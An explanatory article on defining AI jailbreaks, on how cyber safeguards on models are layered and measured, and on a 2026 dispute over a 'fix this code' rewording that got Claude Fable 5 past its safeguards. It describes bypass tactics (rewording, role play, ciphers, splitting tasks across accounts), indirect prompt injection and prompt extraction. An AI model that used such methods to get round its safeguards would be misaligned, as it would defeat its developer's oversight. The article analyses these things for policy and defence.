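# What counts as an AI jailbreak, and when AI-written exploit code is legitimate security testing

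## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the safeguards on AI models

An AI jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to stop it from giving harmful help. The term is hard to apply in cybersecurity because security engineers often need the same help to repair software that developers most want to keep from criminals. For example, an engineer and a criminal may both want code that makes a flawed program misbehave. The engineer runs it to confirm that the flaw is real and, later, that the repair works, while the criminal runs it against someone else's machine.

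Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. Judging a dispute like this requires some software security vocabulary and some knowledge of how AI companies restrict their models.

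### One bug, from flaw to patch

The Heartbleed bug of 2014, in a widely used encryption library, worked roughly as follows. A server lets other computers check that a connection is still alive. The other computer sends a short word and a number giving the word's length. The server stores the word in a buffer, a small stretch of its memory, and then sends it back. The programmer forgot to make the server check the number, so if someone sends a four-letter word and gives its length as 500, the server sends back the four letters and the 496 characters that come after them in memory. Those characters might be junk, or they might include another customer's password.

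A flaw like this is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the system stops working. The over-reading server's flaw harms confidentiality. A bug with no effect on security, such as a misspelt menu, is outside the definition.

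Vulnerabilities in the catalogue have a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The CVE program authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others to assign the numbers, each within its own area. Each number consists of a year and a serial number. PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* gives the example of Heartbleed, which is CVE-2014-0160. The number lets people be sure they mean the same flaw, but it doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes an industry commentator who put the yearly total at over 48,000, up from around 6,500 a decade earlier, which is too many for any security team to treat them all as emergencies.

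Some flaws have no number yet because the people who could fix them don't know that they exist. IBM's *What is a zero-day exploit?* explains that these are called zero-day vulnerabilities because the maker has had zero days to fix them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the AI industry body the Frontier Model Forum, reports that nearly every company treats a model's ability to discover zero-day exploits as a major threshold. Models have since crossed that threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports that while the company was testing its GPT-6 Astra model on known flaws in a browser component, the model found two unknown flaws and used them.

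An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For the over-reading server, the whole exploit is one message with a false length. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit. An engineer sends the message to a test copy of the server, sees too many characters come back, and stops. A weaponised exploit also has the parts an attack needs. It might work reliably against many versions of the server, repeat the request thousands of times, pick passwords out of the results and hide its traces.

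Exploits also differ in how much control they give the attacker. One benchmark in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) awards 0.2 for crashing a program and 1.0 for a control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program does next. The degree of control is separate from weaponisation, because a hijack that works once in a laboratory can still be a proof of concept, and an exploit that only leaks memory can do great damage once someone has automated it.

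A patch is the change that removes the vulnerability, here a line or two that compares the stated length with the real one. It protects only the machines where it is installed, and attackers can use it to locate the vulnerability. Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch or a public report.

To check that the patch works, an engineer can send the message with the false length to both the old and new versions. The old version should return 500 characters, and the new version should return none. Ordinary messages can't test the patch, because the old version handled those correctly too. The run on the old version is easy to skip but just as important, because it shows that the message triggers the bug. Without it, the engineer can't tell whether the message failed on the new version because of the patch or for another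 reason, such as different settings on the test machine or the message never reaching the faulty code.

Patches can also be incomplete. A programmer in a hurry might reject only lengths above 100. A false length of 50 would then still leak 46 characters, and only someone who varies the original exploit would notice. So a tester doing defensive work often needs a working trigger to verify a fix.

### The layers of safeguards

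AI companies use several safeguards against harmful requests, hoping that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

In refusal training, developers train the model itself on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model can use the whole conversation, so a stated purpose or a worrying turn ten messages in can affect its answer, but it usually can't check whether the stated purpose is true. The Frontier Model Forum describes this training as changing surface behaviour while leaving the underlying dangerous capability in place, which is why unusual prompts can bring that capability out.

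OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence of how well such training holds up. With the production safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to break older GPT models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data.

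Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Some screen text, and others screen activations, the numerical patterns inside the model as it composes an answer. In Astra's higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the answer when those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether the answer resumes or stops. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that flags sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides what to block. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that Fable 5 also uses two stages, checking activations first and then using a classifier.

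On Fable models, these checks also cover files, search results and memory, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that content the user never typed can trigger a block. An engineer who uploads a project with an old exploit in its test folder could plausibly be blocked this way. Classifiers also lack the wider context of a request. The Frontier Model Forum points out that users can split a malicious job into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, and a tester and a thief can ask for the same message in the same words. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

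A classifier's block and the model's own refusal can look alike to the user. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that software connecting to Fable 5 receives the same "refusal" label for both, with a separate field that identifies the classifier responsible. Anyone investigating a suspected jailbreak needs that detail, because a prompt that bypasses one safeguard may not bypass the other.

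Fallback lets Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answer when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to a Fable model. The user sees a notice of the switch and can still get some help, but without the stronger model's skill. Opus has its own safety systems, which may block the request again. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fallback still applies to Fable 5.2. A request that the classifier misses goes to the Fable model as usual.

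Access limits depend on who the user is. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI's equivalent for approved defenders is Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Vetting supplies context that a prompt cannot prove, but it is weak evidence of what an approved person will do later. Credentials can also be false, people can change jobs, and thieves can steal accounts.

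Monitoring after the fact can detect a series of exploit requests even when no single one looked alarming. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, and may restrict or ban them, or apply a stricter refusal boundary to their later requests. By the time a company detects a pattern, the user may already have the code. The company also cannot see what happens on the user's own computer, or what the same person asks a rival's model. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", since it can affect defenders too.

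Neither company expects its safeguards to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to them. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it then moved to block them. In software security, the CVE Program tells the organizations that assign its identifiers that bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An AI classifier looks a lot like such a technique, so by that standard, one prompt getting through is weak evidence that the whole system is broken.

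### Dual use

In security, a capability is dual use when it helps both defenders and attackers. Finding the missing length check and writing the message that proves it is missing are both dual use. Even the patch has some value to an attacker. Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual use, and sorts them by how much each helps either side. Ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders, so Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it. Fixing an already identified flaw counts as benign.

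Exploit development falls in between. Professionals do it every day in authorised tests, and Anthropic says their work differs from the harmful kind in who does it and under what authorisation. Anthropic cannot yet limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, so it aims to block exploit development on Fable 5. An engineer might therefore get a patch for the over-reading server from Fable 5 but be blocked when asking for the message that would test the patch.

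Anyone judging a real case, whether at an AI company, on a security team or in a government office, has to answer four questions. The first is whether the user got past a safeguard or the model gave help that its developer meant to allow. The second is how much a failed safeguard matters, given what other tools already offer. The third is whether the code only demonstrates the flaw or also has the extra parts that an attack needs. The fourth is who is asking, and who gave them permission to test the system. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a student may trick a classifier and get only a textbook exercise, and a vetted engineer may get a dangerous exploit without bypassing any safeguard.

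## Deciding whether a safeguard was bypassed

Whether a user got past a safeguard depends on what counts as a jailbreak. Developers and standards bodies agree on the obvious cases, such as a disguised request that gets a model to write ransomware, but they disagree about whether to count failed attempts, harmless results and people who get past a safeguard without meaning to.

### The published definitions

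Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This covers every layer of safeguards, including classifiers, and leaves out the user's motive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card refers to "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". This wording includes the prompt's harmful purpose and names only one layer, refusal training. OpenAI doesn't always use this narrow sense, since the same card describes classifiers as making jailbreaks much more difficult.

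In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means the attacker is the system's main user. The definition includes misuse only as an example, so the restriction does not have to concern anything dangerous.

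MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. Its paper, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as "user-provided input intended to circumvent safety constraints to elicit otherwise restricted behaviors". The paper's framing comes from a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The ISO/IEC draft defines jailbreaking more loosely, as getting a system to do something its developers did not intend, which could include getting a bank's help line to write a limerick.

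Google and Microsoft are helping Anthropic draft a shared scale for jailbreak severity, and researchers from Google and Google DeepMind co-wrote the MLCommons paper. Because these are joint documents, they don't establish how Google or Microsoft uses the word "jailbreak" for its own products.

| Definition | Unusual technique | User's intent | Failure of a safeguard | Harm in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
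| Anthropic | Required | Not mentioned | Required | Not required |
| OpenAI | Required (an "adversarial" prompt) | Required, as the prompt's purpose | Not required; an attempt is enough | Required as the aim |
| NIST | Any prompt from the main user | Required | Not required; an attempt is enough | Not required |
| MLCommons | Any input from the user | Required | Not required; an attempt is enough | Not required, though the benchmark scores harm |

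The column on failure affects how people should read test results. When OpenAI reports that Astra refused most of a set of jailbreaks, it is counting prompts that didn't work as jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's definition, those prompts were only attempts. A claim that somebody "tested 500 jailbreaks" could therefore mean that they found 500 ways around a product's safeguards, or none.

### A test in four questions

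An investigator can turn these elements into four questions about a case. Did the developer have a safeguard meant to stop this output? Did the safeguard fail? Did unusual prompting cause the failure? Was the output harmful? If the answers to the first three are yes, the user bypassed a safeguard. The fourth answer shows whether the bypass was harmful.

The test leaves out intent because an investigator can rarely establish it from a transcript, and because the developer must fix the same flaw whether a thief or a curious student found it. Intent matters more when the company decides whether to ban the account.

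The first question is hard to answer because the safety margin covers some things that developers would be happy to allow. For example, if other widely available models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic calls finding it low-risk dual use and blocks it only as part of the margin. If they can't, Anthropic considers the work high-risk and intends to block it. A competitor's new model could therefore move a request from high-risk to low-risk, even though neither Fable 5 nor the prompt has changed.

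Whether a safeguard failed can also be a matter of degree, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and an attacker can keep trying. In some of OpenAI's tests, an attacker model adapts its approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. If a safeguard holds 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63%.

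To find out whether rewording the request caused the failure, an investigator can send the plain and reworded versions several times each and compare the results. If the classifier blocks the plain version every time and usually lets the reworded one through, the rewording is probably responsible. If both get through about half the time, the rewording made no difference.

NIST sorts manual jailbreak techniques into two groups, both easy to recognise as unusual. The first makes the model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety training, for instance by giving it a character to play. The second puts the request into a form that the safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher or a rarely used language. Ordinary English that happens to work is harder to classify. It seems best to call such wording unusual if it changes the safeguard's decision without changing the help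 requested. One drawback is that, under this definition, some people will bypass a safeguard by accident.

### Five cases

Suppose someone openly asks Fable 5 for an exploit against the over-reading server from the Heartbleed example, and the classifier fails to flag the request. The safeguard existed and failed, but the user did nothing unusual, so this is a miss rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic also separates classifiers that fail to detect dangerous content from classifiers that users trick. A miss isn't a jailbreak under NIST's definition either, since a person who asks openly isn't trying to get around anything, but the loose wording in the ISO draft could still cover it. A miss can do as much damage as a jailbreak, and more people can repeat it because it takes no skill. To fix a miss, the developer has to improve the classifier's coverage of ordinary requests, whereas fixing a jailbreak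 means making the classifier more resistant to tricks.

Suppose the classifier blocks the engineer's request and the engineer rewords it. If the new request is for a patch, the engineer hasn't bypassed the safeguard, because a patch is a different thing, which Anthropic meant to allow. But if the engineer describes the same exploit as a test for the patch and gets the same code, the new wording has caused the safeguard to fail.

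The definitions classify this second version differently. Under NIST's definition, an engineer who only wanted to be clearer has not jailbroken the model, but a thief who copies the engineer's sentence word for word has. Under a definition based on technique, either both people have jailbroken the model or neither has. The technique-based definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain a classifier, because the classifier receives the same words from both people. The dispute over Fable 5 began with a request much like this one.

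A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation, and users have often gotten models to repeat it. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't try to prevent this, so for Claude the answer to the first question is no and the test stops there. Another company might build a shopping assistant on the same model and tell it to keep its instructions secret. A customer who extracted them would defeat a real restriction, which would count as a jailbreak under the ISO draft, though the harm would be commercial. NIST has a separate term for this, prompt extraction, and usually treats it as an attack on privacy. It cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

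The fourth case is a prompt injection hidden in a web page. A user asks an AI agent to summarise the page, where invisible text tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. If the agent follows that instruction, unusual text has caused harm and has probably got past a safeguard. The answer to all four questions could be yes, even though the user is the victim and wrote none of the text. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the model reads and doesn't have to type into the system. Goel and colleagues also reserve "jailbreak" for text that the user supplies. The four questions should therefore apply only when the person prompting the model is also the person who receives its output.

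People still disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy did the same, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note from January 2024. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under the wider heading of direct prompting attacks and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the way an application joins untrusted text to a more trusted party's instructions. On that account, a user can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt to override, and can also commit a direct prompt injection that few people would worry about, such as getting a shoe shop's assistant to discuss politics. That may also be a jailbreak by NIST's definition, since the shop restricted the assistant's outputs, but it isn't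 one by OpenAI's, because the user didn't seek harmful help.

OpenAI's (2026) public Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private programmes. Companies also measure the two separately. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The security firm Gray Swan, using its own attacks, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures how easily a user could get Astra to write ransomware.

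In the last case, a developer switches off the safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI runs some biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities. If such a model explains something dangerous, neither it nor the tester has bypassed a safeguard. The result shows what a successful jailbreak might make available, but not how hard the jailbreak would be.

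But "safeguards off" often means that only some safeguards are off. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, for instance, leave the refusal training in place, so a prompt that succeeds in those tests has still bypassed one safeguard.

Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it to stop refusing requests. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and distinguishes it from jailbreaking because it doesn't depend on a prompt. Goel and colleagues list retraining as a jailbreak attack, which seems inconsistent with their own definition of a jailbreak as input from a user.

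### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Events that get a yes to the first three questions can still vary widely. Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds according to what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets through the classifier but reaches only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the classifier exists to prevent. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

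For the over-reading server, a minor jailbreak might get Fable 5 to point out the missing length check, which many weaker models could also find. A narrow harmful one might produce a working attack on that kind of server but fail on everything else. With a universal one, the same prompt would also work for ransomware, stealing passwords and hiding the traces. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, and nobody had found a universal one by then.

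The scheme conflates the harm in the output with the number of tasks the prompt works for, though the two can vary separately. A prompt that unlocked everything within the safety margin and nothing beyond it would be broad but still minor. The "minor" rating also depends on where the developer set the boundary between the margin and the behaviour it wants to stop. Anthropic both set that boundary and assigned the rating, so an outsider who thinks finding vulnerabilities is dangerous in itself could accept all the facts and still reject the rating.

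"Universal" has several meanings too. When Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures across many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. That rule is easy to check, but it excludes a prompt that gets four of the five answers, which might be nearly as dangerous. NIST calls an attack universal if it works across a range of separate queries, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore not work on Astra.

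### The resilience gap

The MLCommons benchmark measures how much known jailbreak techniques weaken a model overall. It begins with 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, privacy and violent crime. The tester sends each prompt to the model unaltered, and an AI judge marks every answer as violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating answers is the safety score. Software then rewrites every prompt using each of a set of publicly known tactics, such as role play and translation, and the same judge marks the new answers. The difference is the resilience gap:

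Resilience gap = safety score on plain prompts − safety score under attack

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models and found that the average score fell from 79.89% on plain prompts to 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 19.8 percentage points. For five models that take images as well as text, the average fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, a gap of about 25.3 points. All 39 text models scored worse under attack, and 35 of them dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. The plain score matters as much as the gap because it means the judge marked about a fifth of the text models' answers as violating even without an attack.

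A gap can be small because the models scored poorly to begin with. The sexual content category had the smallest gap of the 12, at 6.4 points, but it also had the lowest score in both columns, falling from 59.28% to 52.87%.

The judge is a weaker point. On a human-labelled test set that included attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. With that false-alarm rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score only about 70%. The models averaged nearly 80% on the plain prompts, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms there. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on strange prompts. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but they argue that its errors are stable and that grading each model against a reference model compensates for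 much of the noise. That helps with comparing models, but it doesn't make the 19.8 points a reliable measure of how often jailbreaks work.

The choice of tactics also affects the result. The benchmark gives each tactic equal weight, so adding a few weak ones would make every model look more resilient. Nearly every text tactic cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had a negligible effect overall. One image tactic worked on every prompt with one model and on none with another.

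The paper doesn't name the tested models, all of which had openly available weights, and none of the 12 categories is devoted to cybersecurity. The figures are therefore weak evidence about Fable 5 or Astra. MLCommons had planned a full version for early 2026 but still lists the benchmark as a draft. In February 2026 it published a method for sorting single-prompt attacks by how they manipulate the model, which assigns each attack to exactly one category. This should make it easier to see whether two testers tried the same range of tactics.

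An average over many attacks also doesn't measure what an attacker cares about, which is finding one that works. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and don't offer their score as an assessment of risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a measure closer to the attacker's concern. It ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

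## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

The US government already distrusted Anthropic when Fable 5 came out. Earlier in 2026, the two had fought over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a few companies through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers do. According to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government approved a list of 111 more organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

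On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that called for developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials complained that the company hadn't waited for the order's clearinghouse, which could have signed off on the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government hadn't objected.

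Both sides knew that the safeguards could fail, and Anthropic had said so publicly at launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, as the think tank CNAS recounts in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). No tester had found a universal jailbreak.

### What the Amazon researchers did

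Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had researchers testing Fable 5 within days of its release but hasn't published their report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She has given the most detailed public account.

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The planted flaws make the test more informative because the model couldn't have read about them in its training data. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps.

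Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, because a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw, but neither account makes this clear. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that the ability to write a proof of concept seemed to be what alarmed the White House.

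As Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'*, the technique could help an attacker because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Someone could give Fable 5 another organisation's code, ask for repairs, and read the changes to learn where the flaws were. However, Stamos said that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug. He added that Amazon didn't claim otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

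### The shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the technique first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that he also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

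At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The contents of those calls aren't public. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, although CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have broken the safeguards.

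The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, by flyingpenguin, quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls came as "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and the company had not done so when the controls arrived.

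Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal backing novel and uncertain. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. It suspended both models for everyone, and had switched off Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

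The worldwide suspension seems to have been intended, not an accident of drafting. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The case for the restriction

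David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's argument in a post on June 13. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it at length. Sacks reasoned that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have Mythos. He argued that because Anthropic itself had told the world that Mythos was dangerous and needed regulation, it had a duty to patch any vulnerability, "big or small". He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that "Dario refused" when the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model.

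There are good reasons for this view. Anthropic had described Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied to a model, and researchers got past one of them within days with an ordinary request. The warning also came from a major Anthropic investor, which had a financial reason to keep quiet. According to Kahn, the underlying model, Mythos, was the first to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

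This also lets officials answer the complaint that they singled out one company. An official told Axios that the administration didn't view other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The same gap in safeguards puts more at risk in a stronger model. The government may also not have known on June 12 how the technique would perform on harder code, and it could reasonably have wanted the model offline until someone found out.

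The argument fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards for "fix this code" to get past and was available only to vetted organisations. Controls on Mythos 5 make more sense as a response to the older worry about who had access. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House hadn't raised this when the two sides discussed the jailbreak.

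Sources also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company initially maintained that the issue wasn't real and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a company that thinks a finding is trivial might offer to discuss it but decline to take down its main product within 90 minutes. Another administration source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

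### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris thought the government had mistaken ordinary repair work for an attack. Defenders need a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm they work. Each task depends on finding the flaw, so she concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

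Moussouris also claims that this "is not a guardrail bypass", which is harder to accept. Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws in the code, but it identified them when asked for a patch, a request Anthropic meant to allow. By the test in the previous section, this counts as a bypass if the wording caused the change. That holds even if the safeguard was in the wrong place, as Moussouris thinks it was.

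Readers might also wonder about her independence, since Anthropic chose her as its reviewer. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, the letter was dated June 14 and addressed to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The number of signatories grew from about 40 on the first evening to more than 120, including security staff from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

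The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and weaponising exploits, but called them "not uniquely good". They said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same kind of review. They wrote that AI systems had been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". They also said security professionals had been joking about Fable 5's overcautious safeguards since launch day.

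Apart from Moussouris, the signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is weak evidence of what the researchers got from Fable 5. It is good evidence of what security teams already do with AI.

The signatories also argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. This seems to conflict with their claim that other models could do the same work, but both can be true if they concern different tasks. Many models could perform the reviews in Amazon's report, but the Glasswing partners had also lost Mythos 5, which could do more. The claim about superhuman bug-finding shows that singling out Fable 5 made little sense, but someone who shared Jassy's worry about every frontier model could also use it to argue for wider controls.

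### Anthropic's replication test

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. On the night of the shutdown, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had been used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company later gave a fuller account of its tests.

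Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the report's results, both in finding the vulnerabilities and in exploiting one of them. It reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. Those models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

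The exploit result is the more striking of the two because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. An attacker who wanted that particular code did not need Fable 5, let alone a jailbreak. The result also undercuts Sacks's description of the technique as one that let people operate "a cyber weapon", at least for the examples in the report.

The test can't show how much more the technique might have unlocked. If Haiku can exploit a flaw, the flaw is too easy to reveal any difference between Haiku and Mythos. To measure that, a tester would have to give Fable 5 code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, say "fix this code", and see whether it found them. Anthropic hasn't published such a test. Its statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" covers only what the researchers got, and a determined attacker might have got more.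 Anthropic also ran the replication itself, and it doesn't give the code or the number of attempts each model needed.

Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case for its safeguards and rates the jailbreak as minor. This assessment seems right for the vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. It is less clearly right for the exploit, because Anthropic aims to block exploit development on Fable 5. The company could answer that there is little reason to block a demonstration exploit when Haiku can write it too.

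Anthropic also changed how it described Amazon's finding. Axios reported that during the calls on June 12, company officials argued that the finding didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, Anthropic was calling the technique a method of bypassing the safeguards and had trained a new classifier to stop it.

### The demand to block every jailbreak

It was never quite clear what the government wanted Anthropic to do. Sacks wrote only of fixing "the jailbreak", but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. thezvi pointed out that the difference was crucial, because Anthropic could probably block one known technique within days, even if doing so was pointless, but no company could promise that nobody would ever find another.

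CNAS's explanation is that a safeguard learns from examples which requests to allow and which to refuse. Better examples make it more accurate, but people can word a request in endless ways, and no model generalises perfectly to wordings it hasn't seen. The safeguard will therefore allow some harmful requests, and attackers can search for them.

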